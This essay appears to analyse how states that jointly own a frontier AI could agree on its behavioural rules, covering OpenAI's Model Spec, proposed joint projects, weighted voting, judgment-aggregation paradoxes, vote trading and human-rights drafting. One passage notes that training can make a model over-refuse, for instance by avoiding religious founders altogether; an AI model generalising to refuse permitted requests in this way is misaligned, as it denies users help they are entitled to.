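# How states that jointly own an AI could settle disputed values in its behavioural rules

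## What a jointly owned AI's rules would contain, and where states would disagree

A model specification is a written set of rules for how an AI model should behave, which the model's developer uses to guide its training. The rules cover, for example, which requests the model should refuse, whose instructions it should follow when two people want different things, and how it should handle questions on which people disagree. Some companies call theirs a constitution. Companies have written most of these documents so far, for models they own.

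Several proposals would have governments jointly build and own a frontier AI model, meaning one at or near the best that anyone can currently build. Each participating government, or member state, would hold a share of the ownership and a vote. Like a company, the project would need a model specification, but writing one would be harder. A company's chief executive can settle an argument about blasphemy by picking an answer, while member states would have to reconcile their different constitutions, criminal codes, courts and voters.

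### What a model specification contains

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first published its Model Spec in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the design. Its central feature is the "chain of command", which gives every instruction and every rule in the document a level of authority. Instructions come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on the model, and from users. When instructions or rules conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. It should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because the rule against doing so outranks any user's request. But it should generally agree if a user asks to be made fun of, because the rule against abuse ranks below a user's request.

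Users and deployers (the businesses or agencies that offer the model to the public) cannot override binding rules. OpenAI keeps these rules few, and most are prohibitions against contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, breaking laws, or undermining the chain of command. Defaults apply when nobody has expressed a preference, and users and deployers can change them. Some defaults, such as tone, may shift with the context, while others, such as truthfulness, change only on an explicit instruction, so that whoever changes them knows it.

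Rules this general leave gaps, and OpenAI fills some of them with worked examples. Each gives a short request, one acceptable answer and usually one unacceptable answer, often close to the line between the two. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer provides the plan, while the unacceptable one opens with ethical questions that the user never raised. When cases vary too much for a single example, the document lists considerations to weigh, such as whether an action can be undone.

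A joint project could adopt this whole structure, but two problems would remain. The first is that OpenAI sits at the top of its own chain of command, which has no obvious place for a member state. A government ranked as a deployer could change defaults in its own public services but could not change a binding rule. With a higher rank, it could forbid things to everyone on its territory. The second problem is the rule against breaking laws. This rule is mostly neutral for a company, but among owners whose laws contradict each other it brings in the dispute that the specification should settle, since the same satire can be legal in one member state and a crime in another.

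OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not tell even a very capable model which trade-off between values to make, though it can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there is an objective test of success. The company also does not let its models decide which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, because that would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A group of governments would have even more reason to refuse, since each would want to know whose morality the model had picked up.

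### Joint projects in late 2026

The most developed case for a joint project is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, an Oxford-led memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (November 2025). It addresses "AI bridge powers", countries with real talent, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. According to the memo, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. A country outside the leading two can buy foreign models and become dependent, or hold back and become weak.

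Their solution relies on the fact that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. States can therefore split the training cost and each pay their own share of the running cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article presenting the memo, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a single leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that the method behind such figures is unreliable. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the US and China, which is generous because the number includes people who left for American laboratories long ago and may not want to go home.

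The memo uses values as an argument for building a joint model. Foreign developers choose what content to favour in training, what behaviour to reinforce and which cultural norms to build into a model's answers, and every application built on the model inherits those choices. The companion article says these choices are made in Beijing and San Francisco. Neither text proposes behavioural rules for the joint model. The memo says that bridge powers share an interest in protecting "their values and way of life", but it doesn't address the possibility that those values differ between states, and sharing a single model makes such differences hard to avoid. Others have proposed voting rules for joint projects, which would determine who decides but not what rules they should write.

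Events in June 2026 made the worry about dependency concrete. Anthropic, a US developer, had just given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil 2026) recounts that the government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing its newest model, GPT-5.6, and later lifted both restrictions. The paper describes governments and analysts weighing several responses, including pooling resources to build frontier models, developing national models, adopting AI faster, and controlling some part of the supply chain that the US cannot do without.

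The nearest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). France, Germany and the European Commission drove the plan, which was announced in November 2025, with a launch expected in late March (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*). In February 2026, its funding, location and leadership were still open (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*). It launched on 2 December. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as an open, non-profit research lab and lists seven founding states (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) alongside the Commission. It starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million of seed money over five years, and the participating countries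 plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year. The lab is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

Those numbers are modest for a frontier effort. A hundred million chip-hours a year is about 11,400 chips running continuously, less than half the number already in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, and the starting budget is well below the Oxford-led memo's estimate of what one leading training run will cost in 2027. The lab also only partly fits the definition of a joint project, because so much of its money is private. It may not have a model that answers the public for some time. Its early priorities include robotics-style "physical AI" and models that simulate how the world works, and the think tank CFG notes that the lab plans to hand over the ventures it has incubated once private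 investors can support them. If one of those ventures released a chatbot, the venture's own management might write the rules.

Other intergovernmental projects are further from joint ownership of an AI. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) reports that Canada is joining Europe's shared supercomputer network, which pools machines without committing anyone to a common model. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes as a body for cooperation and governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the Commission, asked for mandatory testing of companies' frontier models before release and for states to consider a new international body. Stanciuc's *Dutch government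 publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) lists the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among those that did not sign.

As of early December 2026, no intergovernmental project is publicly known to have drafted behavioural rules for a model, so evidence on how states might do it has to come from elsewhere.

### Four disputes and three imagined states

Four requests show where the trouble would lie. None is exotic, and a widely used model could expect to receive all of them.

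A user might ask for a rude poem to post online about a sitting president's vanity and cowardice. Some states prosecute insults to the head of state, while others treat them as ordinary politics. Joint ownership makes the request more awkward because the president may lead one of the governments that own the model.

A drama student asks an AI for a comic sketch in which the founder of a major religion loses an argument with his landlord. Some readers see this as mild comedy, while others consider any mockery of the founder an offence.

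A police officer might upload a photograph of a crowd outside parliament and ask the model to use social media to identify the woman with the red banner. The officer may suspect her of throwing a bottle, or she may only have attended a march that the government had not authorised. A rule that the model should simply serve its user would leave out her interests, although she has the most to lose.

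A sixteen-year-old boy tells the AI that he is gay and that his parents do not know, and asks whether to tell them. One government would want the AI to give warm, practical advice and a helpline number, while another would consider that answer harmful to a minor. Both would say they were protecting children. Refusing to answer would not be a compromise, because it would leave the boy without help and give the second government most of what it wanted.

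The sketch about the landlord is the most useful of the four examples for following an argument through, here between three imagined member states. State A protects religious satire by law, State B punishes it, and State C allows it and bans only incitement, meaning words that stir up hatred or violence against believers. A and C would let the model write the sketch, and B would not. If the ending were changed so that the neighbours drive the founder's followers out of town while the audience cheers, A would still see satire and B would still see a crime, but C would have to decide whether the sketch was now incitement.

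These positions reflect different kinds of disagreement. A and B may disagree over a value, with officials in B holding that mocking the sacred is wrong in itself, even if nobody is hurt and nobody complains, and A giving that consideration no weight. Or they may hold the same values but rank them differently, with B caring about free expression much as A does but putting public peace above it because earlier sketches led to riots. A and C could share both the values and the ranking, adopt the same sentence against incitement, and still disagree about how it applies to the cheering audience.

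Negotiators need to know which kind of disagreement they face, because the remedies differ. States can settle a dispute over application with a worked example, by deciding about the cheering audience once and writing the decision down. A dispute over ranking needs an agreed priority or a condition, such as that the model refuses only where there is a real prospect of violence. When states disagree over a value itself, better wording will not help much. Either one side gives way, or the states take the rule out of the shared core (the rules that apply in every member state) and each handles the matter in a national version, a variant or set of added rules fitted to its own law.

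B's opening demand is that the model refuse to write the sketch, either because B considers the subject sacred or because it fears riots. One way to find out which is to ask whether B would let the model write the sketch for a scholar who will read it alone and never publish it. If B agrees, its concern is probably public peace, and there is something to negotiate. If B still refuses, its concern is probably sanctity, and there is probably nothing to negotiate.

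OpenAI's staff found that "real consensus is often possible" once they wrote down the trade-offs precisely enough to make disagreements concrete, and the company wants its text to sharpen disagreements instead of covering them with agreeable language. This is somewhat encouraging, but the staff shared an employer and a process for final approval. Among states, precision could just as well show that an apparent agreement was only verbal. Diplomats often keep a phrase vague to avoid exposing this, and each government then reads it in its own way, sometimes for decades. A model cannot leave the matter open in the same way. When the student asks for the sketch, the model has to write it, water it down or refuse, and each of these favours one side or another.

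### From agreed text to behaviour

Suppose A, B and C agree on two sentences: "The model may write satire about religion. It must not incite hatred against believers." Many steps remain before a model follows these rules, and the disagreement can return at nearly every one.

The disagreement can return during drafting, after the vote. Translators must render "incite" and "hatred" in each official language, and national courts may already have interpreted the words they choose. Revision is another problem. OpenAI usually writes its behaviour specification zero to three months ahead of the present, and amends it as users find gaps and models gain new abilities. Three governments that had to approve every amendment could hardly keep that pace. If they left amendments to the project's staff, the staff would be settling disputes that the governments had meant to settle themselves.

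Developers next write or generate a large number of example requests with suitable answers, because two sentences are too little to train on. Whoever prepares these examples decides what the two sentences left open. A team from A might include crude sketches among the good answers while a team from B included only gentle ones, and both could truthfully say they had followed the text.

In post-training, developers teach a model that already predicts text how to behave by adjusting it so that answers like the good examples become more likely. But OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations. For example, a model trained to refuse hateful sketches might learn to avoid religious founders altogether. B would then have its ban without winning a vote, and A might not notice for some time.

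In much of post-training, people or other AI models score the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Graders from A and B would score the landlord sketch very differently. Averaging their scores may reward a sketch so bland that neither state would have asked for it. If an AI model does the grading, somebody still has to tell it what counts as incitement or trust what it learned in its own training.

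Testing should catch such drift. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many statements in its specification as possible with a small number of examples. That is reasonable for a company that wants an overview, but with so few examples, the result for a disputed rule depends heavily on which ones are chosen. The model may pass with the landlord and fail with the cheering audience, so the states would have to negotiate the tests as well as the text. They would also have to agree on what happens after a failure. OpenAI treats a mismatch between behaviour and specification as a serious bug and may correct either one. In a joint project, changing the text to match the model would mean reopening negotiations between the states.

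Even if the shared model passes every test, other parts of the product also affect what users see. OpenAI notes that its specification covers the model but not the whole product, which also includes usage policies, monitoring and other layers. B could accept the shared model and add a filter that blocks every sketch about the founder without breaking any rule about the model's behaviour. The Oxford-led memo would leave states even more room to diverge, because members would pool the early, expensive training and let their national companies concentrate on post-training and applications. Firms in A, B and C would then carry out most of the steps that determine whether a user gets the sketch, after the shared work had ended. A shared core of rules would bind those firms only if the joint model's licence required them to train for it and let the other owners check.

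## Voting rules and theories of agreement

Member states need a way to adopt a shared core before anyone can oblige national firms to train for it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out a detailed scheme. MacAskill defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would copy Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but they are worth checking because the scheme would put the model specification to a vote and gives numbers for that vote.

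### The arithmetic of "Intelsat for AGI"

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, and eight other founding states (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", which broadly means those that neither train frontier models without the project's permission nor attack its members. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy some of it, but only countries would vote.

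Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the US has on its own. Major decisions would need two thirds. MacAskill counts decisions about the fundamental parts of the model specification as major, along with deploying a model and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Everyone except the US together holds 48%, so the US can block any major decision. The US and all the other founders together hold 67%, only a third of a percentage point above the threshold. The eight smaller founders average 1.9 points each, so losing one of their votes would usually defeat a proposal that had no support outside the founding group.

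The US therefore needs another 14.7 points to pass a rule, about three tenths of the votes it does not hold. This is close to Intelsat's original arrangement. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes and needed another 12.5 points, also about three tenths of the rest, for fourteen kinds of important decision. After 60 days without agreement, 8.5 extra points were enough to settle budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5, so with their support the US could pass a budget even if all of Europe objected.

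All this assumes that every share counts towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares did not count, the American 52 points would be 67.5% of the remaining 77, and the US could pass rules alone. Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points, which seems unlikely. But if unsold shares do not count either, the US would also hold 67.5% on the day the project opens, and the owners might well adopt their first specification around then. MacAskill also leaves it unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. If it does not, the opening American share is 52 out of 67, or 78%. Including unsold and non-voting shares in the total would stop the US from passing rules alone, but each of those shares would then work as a vote against every proposal.

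The body of the proposal also requires two thirds of the founders, six of the nine, to agree, which would stop the US from acting alone under any of these counts. MacAskill leaves this condition out of the draft treaty at the end, where two thirds of the vote share is enough for a major decision, including amending the treaty. Negotiators who worked from the draft would lose the condition that matters most to a country like New Zealand, which might own very little equity but counts as one of the nine founders.

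The draft treaty contains one rule about the AI's values, which is that the AI should not be loyal to one state or individual. That would probably rule out a model that writes rude poems about every president except one. The rule would not settle the dispute over the landlord sketch, because a model with no loyalty to any state can still follow one state's idea of blasphemy. If the owners treated the sketch as ordinary business instead of a fundamental part of the specification, a simple majority would settle it, so the US would decide. MacAskill does not say who decides which class a rule belongs to.

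### Unanimity, equal votes and weighted votes

Requiring every state's consent is the obvious protection against an American majority. Under unanimity, B can veto a rule that lets the model write the sketch, and A can veto a rule that makes it refuse. When a treaty negotiation deadlocks like this, each country keeps its own law. But the model will still do something when the student asks, and what it does depends on whoever set its behaviour before the vote. MacAskill would contract the development out to a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the fallback would probably be that company's own specification, and unanimity would then favour whichever state liked it best.

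The World Trade Organization takes its decisions by consensus. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) says that consensus favours the status quo and that members are not equally able to keep up a veto. A small state that blocks a text on its own has to withstand pressure from all the other members, possibly for months.

Equal votes would remove both the American majority and the veto. US officials disliked the idea in the 1960s, and kept the UN and developing countries out of the first Intelsat talks partly because they expected these participants to demand one vote per country. Intelsat's permanent agreements, in force from 1973, combined equal and weighted voting. Each country had one vote in an assembly, while votes in a separate meeting were weighted by use of the system, and the American share was capped at 40%. A member with 40% can still block anything that needs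 two thirds. In a joint project, equal votes could let states that paid for little of the computing bind the one that paid for half of it, and that state might prefer to build alone.

Weighted votes keep the largest funder in the project, and MacAskill defends giving the US 52% of the vote for this reason, arguing that it would not join otherwise. Weighted voting is hard to defend on any other ground as a way of settling values, because owning more chips does not make a country a better judge of what counts as mockery of the sacred.

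Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a rival design in which a company builds the AGI and sells shares worldwide, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Under that limit, no country could alone block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority, provided votes matched shares. Votes might not match shares, because Bostrom also allows share classes with one, ten or a thousand votes each. The design is more decentralised on values than MacAskill's. Each government would set its own rules for using AI products at home, ideally within an agreed international framework, which resembles a shared core with national versions around it. The host country could still ban a product outright.

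It is unclear how much the formal voting rule matters in practice. Intelsat's governing committee took most of its early decisions unanimously, despite its elaborate system of weighted votes. The members may usually have agreed, or those in the minority may have known they would lose a vote and seen no point in forcing one.

### How a vote on each clause can produce a contradiction

Owners who vote on a specification clause by clause can adopt a text that contradicts itself, even if each owner's own views are consistent. Suppose A, B and C disagree about the version of the landlord sketch in which the audience cheers as the neighbours drive the founder's followers out of town. A agrees that this version incites hostility but thinks the model should write satire anyway. B thinks that it is incitement and that the model should refuse. C wants the model to refuse incitement but thinks nobody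 could take such an absurd comedy as a call to action.

| | This satire incites hostility | The model must refuse whatever incites hostility | The model must refuse this satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes | No | No |
| State B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers are inconsistent even though each state's own answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts. Judges can reach one verdict by voting separately on whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it, and the opposite verdict by voting only on liability.

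List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. They considered procedures that treat all members alike and all propositions alike. When the questions include two propositions and their combination, no such procedure can turn every combination of consistent individual views into a collective view that is consistent, covers every question and includes whatever follows from it.

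The table shows why. All three states assume that incitement is the only possible reason for refusing. "This satire incites", "the model must refuse incitement" and "the model need not refuse this satire" each have two supporters, so a procedure that depends only on the number of supporters has to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory. Rejecting them means that the model must refuse the satire even though it does not incite and no rule forbids incitement, which contradicts the states' shared assumption. Later theorems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* summarises, use somewhat different conditions and show that the only procedure that meets them is dictatorship, where the group's view is always that of the same member.

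This is a practical worry for a model specification because documents like OpenAI's contain both general rules and rulings on worked examples. If states voted on both, they would be voting on linked propositions. The people preparing the training data would then find a rule against incitement next to an example that breaks it, and would have to decide which to follow.

A two-thirds threshold does not remove the problem, since every majority in the table is already two thirds. List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, gives the exact condition. A set of propositions is minimally inconsistent if it is contradictory as a whole but dropping any one member makes it consistent. If the largest such set in the text has *k* members, only a majority greater than (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. For three linked clauses the owners need more than two thirds, for four more than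 three quarters, and for ten more than nine tenths. In a long document with many cross-references, the safe threshold moves towards unanimity.

MacAskill's weighted votes happen to avoid contradictions as long as the US holds a veto. The US must accept every clause that passes, so the adopted clauses are consistent if American views are. But the text can still have gaps. Two thirds of the votes might support the rule against incitement, and two thirds might support the finding that the sketch incites, with different allies each time, while the refusal itself falls short of two thirds. A joint project of mid-sized countries with no dominant member would not be protected even against contradictions.

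List and Pettit discuss several solutions. If the states voted only on the premises and accepted what follows, the model would refuse to write the sketch, which would satisfy B. If they voted only on the conclusion, the model would write it, which would satisfy A and C. All three states can work out these results beforehand, so their dispute about satire would become a dispute about which procedure to use. It is also not obvious which propositions are the premises. B derives its judgment of the case from the general rule, while A may be so sure about the case that it takes the sketch as proof that the rule is too broad.

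The states could also vote in sequence and let earlier decisions bind later ones. *Judgment aggregation by quota rules* shows that this keeps the result consistent but can make it depend on the order. With the three states, whoever sets the order chooses among three different specifications. If the states begin with the first two columns, the model must refuse the sketch. If they first decide that the model need not refuse it, and then adopt the general rule against incitement, they have to conclude that the sketch does not incite. If they first decide that the model need not refuse and that the sketch does incite, they have to reject the general rule.

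The states could instead vote on complete drafts, each internally consistent. This prevents contradictions but allows cycles, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. In a cycle, two of the three states prefer the first draft to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. If the members' views fall along a single line from strict to permissive on every question, majority voting is consistent and, with an odd number of members, always gives the middle member's view. The three states' views do not fall along such a line, because A and C reject the refusal for opposite reasons.

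### Trading votes

States can also trade votes instead of voting on each question as they see it. B may care intensely about the sketch and hardly at all about whether police may use the model to identify marchers, while A has the opposite priorities. Both do better if each votes the other's way on the question it cares less about. Eldar (2008), in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*, calls this logrolling and distinguishes it from vote buying, where a state gives aid, a loan or some other benefit in return for a vote. Even vote buying is legal between states, and *International Vote Buying* (2013) describes it as relatively routine, though the same conduct in domestic politics would be bribery or election fraud.

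The argument for vote trading is that a plain yes or no doesn't show how much a voter cares, but every trade also affects the states outside it. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) retells an example by the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams, in which three voters decide on six proposals. Here the voters are states A, B and C, and the proposals are rules for the model. Without trading, all six rules would pass by two votes to one, and each state would gain some points from four of them and lose more on each of the other two. The table shows each state's running total as the trading proceeds.

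| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trading, all six rules pass | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C trade, and two rules fail | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B trade, and two more fail | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| A and C trade, and the last two fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each trade, the two traders gain 2 points each and the absent state loses 6. Every state takes part in two trades and is absent from one, so all three end up 2 points worse off. The numbers are contrived, but the problem is general because traders don't have to count the effects on outsiders. Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading improves on ordinary voting only under strong assumptions. They see more promise in giving each voter a fixed number of votes to spread across several decisions. B could then use most of its votes on blasphemy and have few left for privacy, without making a deal with another state.

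Eldar is more favourable to vote trading, arguing that it lets governments express how strongly they feel about decisions in which they may properly pursue their own interests. In other decisions, such as many of those made by the UN Security Council, governments have a duty to consider the common good, and a state that sells its vote can do real harm. Even there, a package deal can persuade two blocs to drop selfish positions at the same time. Eldar finds the evidence of harm too mixed to justify a ban.

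Votes on a model specification would concern both the common good and national preferences. A rule against helping anyone build a biological weapon concerns the common good, and a government that sold its vote on it for a loan would be cheating everyone else. The rule for the landlord sketch seems closer to a national preference, at least until it enters the shared core and applies in every member state. Eldar also notes that a government's trades can harm its own citizens. If A accepted B's rule on what the model may tell gay teenagers in return for better terms on data centres, both governments might be satisfied, but the sixteen-year-old from the earlier example would be worse off.

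The voting rule determines whose vote is worth buying, since a vote is only worth buying if it changes the outcome. Under MacAskill's weighted count, the United States would seek the votes of states with large equity stakes. If six founders also had to agree, New Zealand's consent could be worth as much as Japan's.

### The power to walk out

States also bargain over the voting rule itself, before there are any votes to trade, and what each state gets depends on what it would have if the talks failed. The mathematician John Nash gave the standard model of such bargaining in 1950. Suppose a joint project is worth 10 to A and B together, while A could secure 6 without B and B could secure 1 without A. Working together then adds 3. Nash's solution splits the 3 equally, so A ends with 7.5 and B with 2.5. If B finds other partners and raises its fallback from 1 to 3, its share rises from 2.5 to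 3.5, even though the project is still worth 10. A could take part of its larger share as rules it likes rather than as money.

Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* that weaker states can fare worse than in Nash's model, where nobody accepts less than they could get alone. When strong states have "go-it-alone power" and will create a new arrangement with or without the others, the old situation is no longer available, and a weak state may join and remain a member although it was better off before. Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and the North American free trade agreement. Rosecrance's review, *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join but disputes the wider explanation of why international institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

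Intelsat's origins fit Gruber's account fairly well. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get. But they secured a promise to renegotiate later, when everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk. MacAskill's draft treaty includes a similar promise, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

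America's partners would have more to bargain with than they did in Intelsat. Forethought's history of Intelsat notes that the US needed little allied technology for satellites but depends on the Netherlands and Taiwan for advanced chips. MacAskill lists threats allies could make, including withholding chipmaking machines and starting their own AGI project. Chips can also give the US leverage. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led project with allies and gives access to advanced chips as one of the main reasons to join. The American decision in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to Mythos also reminded other governments what they might lose by staying outside.

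Most of these threats are too large for a quarrel about values. The Dutch government is unlikely to halt exports of chipmaking machines over a comic sketch. MacAskill would give the leadership of every founding member a switch to shut down the project's data centres, but these switches are meant to deter an American takeover, and nobody would believe a founder who threatened to use one over the rules on satire. In disputes of this size, a state's influence probably depends on how badly the others need it and on whether it can convince them that it cares enough to leave.

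Consensus rules do not remove such differences in power. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003) describes how states bargaining in the WTO and its predecessor use power from outside the rules, "invisibly weighting the process", so that formally equal members reach lopsided results. A joint project could require unanimity and still end up with roughly the specification its strongest member wanted. The weights in MacAskill's scheme at least appear in the treaty, where voters in the smaller countries can see them.

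### Agreement on rules without agreement on reasons

Bargaining can explain why B puts up with a rule it dislikes. Some philosophers have hoped instead that states would willingly accept the same rule, each for its own reasons. The classic example dates from 1947, when a UN commission was starting work on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, sent a questionnaire about human rights to around 150 thinkers and public figures. A committee of philosophers studied the replies and concluded that people with very different beliefs could endorse a common list of rights. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, introduced the published collection in 1949 with the story of a meeting where ideological opponents said they agreed on such a list "on condition that no one asks us why".

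Maritain did not think this settled everything. Rights limit one another in practice, and he expected people to disagree again when they had to decide which right gives way, because they would go back to their ultimate values. The inquiry found agreement on a list of values but left their ranking open. Its evidence is also weaker than its reputation suggests. UNESCO consulted intellectuals, who did not answer to any government, and the UN commission made little use of the results. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who went through the surviving letters for *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), found that most respondents were Western and that they agreed less than is commonly believed.

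The American philosopher John Rawls turned the idea into a theory, most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He describes an overlapping consensus, in which people with conflicting religions and moral outlooks support the same political principles, each for reasons found in their own outlook. Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that holds only while neither side is strong enough to win. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other in this way, though each would have imposed its faith if it could. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power, but if B accepts religious satire only because it lacks the votes to ban it, the rule will last only until B has those votes. Rawls thought, however, that a truce could gradually become a firmer agreement as people grew used to living under it.

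The theory works best where the states already come close to agreeing. All three could support a rule that the model must not help anyone organise an attack on believers, A because it protects individuals, B because it honours the faithful and C because it keeps the peace. They show no sign of similar agreement on the landlord sketch. Rawls, too, asked for less when he moved from one society to the whole world. *The Law of Peoples* (1999) sets out a short list of human rights that decent but illiberal societies could accept. The list includes freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience, but not the full range of free expression that liberal states protect at home.

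In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that judges who could never agree on a theory of free speech often agree on who should win a case, and on a modest reason for it. People can also agree on an abstraction such as equality and dispute nearly every application, but Sunstein thinks agreement on concrete cases does more to let a divided society function. For a model specification, this suggests beginning with the worked examples. A, B and C might approve thirty sample answers about religion and reject twenty others without ever discussing what blasphemy is.

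The states face a problem that Sunstein's judges do not. A later judge who meets a new case can look for a reason that colleagues will accept, but a model trained on fifty examples will answer the fifty-first case by following some pattern it picked up from the others. Even if the states declined to choose a principle, the model will behave as if they had chosen one, possibly one that none of them would have accepted.

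### Social choice and international law as sources of values

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel argues that people who build AI need principles that people with different moral beliefs can regard as fair, and do not need to discover the true morality. He considers three ways to find such principles: looking for an overlapping consensus, whose most likely content is human rights; asking what principles people would choose without knowing their own place in the world; and using social choice, the study of how to combine many people's views into one decision.

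Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers who train models on people's judgments are already combining conflicting views, and should choose openly whom to ask and how to combine the answers. They also raised the option of building several models for groups whose values differ too much. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when graders differ in ways that developers do not record, the usual training method resembles the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it.

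That finding means that if graders from A and B score answers to the student's request and the developers pool the scores, the developers are holding an election under Borda's rule, with the graders as voters. Even if the states had negotiated a two-thirds threshold for the text, post-training would apply a different rule with different voters, and hiring more graders from A would shift the result.

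Other writers would take the values from international law, which states have already negotiated. Bajgar and Horenovsky, in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023), propose that AI systems should respect rights not to be harmed or interfered with, since these rights are widely recognised and already have a body of law behind them. Maas and Olasunkanmi go further in *Treaty-Following AI* (2025) and consider AI agents that refuse actions that would violate a designated treaty. This approach is attractive for owners who have all ratified the same treaty, because none of them can easily call the text foreign.

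A right not to be killed or tortured is fairly clear as an instruction to a model. On satire, religion and family life, human rights treaties combine broad rights with broad permissions to restrict them, and states have signed them with different interpretations in mind. If a joint project adopted such a text, its members would still disagree about what the text requires on these subjects.

### Two objections to shared rules

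The American Anthropological Association made the first objection in 1947, in a statement to the UN commission written mostly by Melville Herskovits. The association asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings if it expressed only the values of Western Europe and America. It argued that people develop within a culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures, and that science has no way to rank one culture above another.

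Julian Steward and other anthropologists soon replied that those who will not judge any culture cannot object to one that persecutes people. The association later changed its position and adopted a declaration in support of human rights in 1999. Letting a government speak for a culture is also a problem, because the boy who asks whether to come out to his parents belongs to his country's culture as much as its ministers do.

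The remaining part of the objection is about who writes the rules. MacAskill admits that the nine founders are unrepresentative and that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way for several countries to have any control over AGI. Even if those nine wrote a specification with excellent rules, people elsewhere would still have reason to ask why they should live with them.

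The other objection is that vague wording, which A and B can each read in their own way, only postpones a dispute. Defenders of vague texts answer that postponement is often useful. It lets states begin to cooperate, and courts can slowly work out the meaning as real cases arise. This is a good answer for treaties but a weaker one for a model, which may handle thousands of cases on its first day, before any court has considered one.

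Somebody would have to interpret the wording in the meantime. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* argues that when WTO members gave up on making decisions politically, the organisation's judicial bodies gained more power than anyone had foreseen, which threatened their legitimacy. In a joint AI project, the equivalent power would go to the staff who write training examples and instruct the graders. The same work suggests keeping consensus as the aim but telling members that a vote will follow if it fails.

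A joint project could combine that with an idea from List and Pettit, who describe groups that let a few members settle contradictions, subject to appeal. A small panel could rule on disputed examples within days and publish its decisions, which the member states could overturn by vote. The states would need to choose the threshold for overturning a decision carefully. If it were two thirds under MacAskill's vote shares, the other states could not overturn any decision without American consent, and the choice of panel members would matter more than the right of appeal.

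## Human rights drafting: the dispute over changing one's religion

Governments with conflicting laws on religion have negotiated shared wording on the subject before. Between 1948 and 1989, members of the United Nations wrote four texts that protect religious freedom, and each time they had to decide whether to mention a right to change one's religion. These negotiators spoke for governments, unlike the thinkers who answered UNESCO's questionnaire, and the UN recorded what they said and how they voted.

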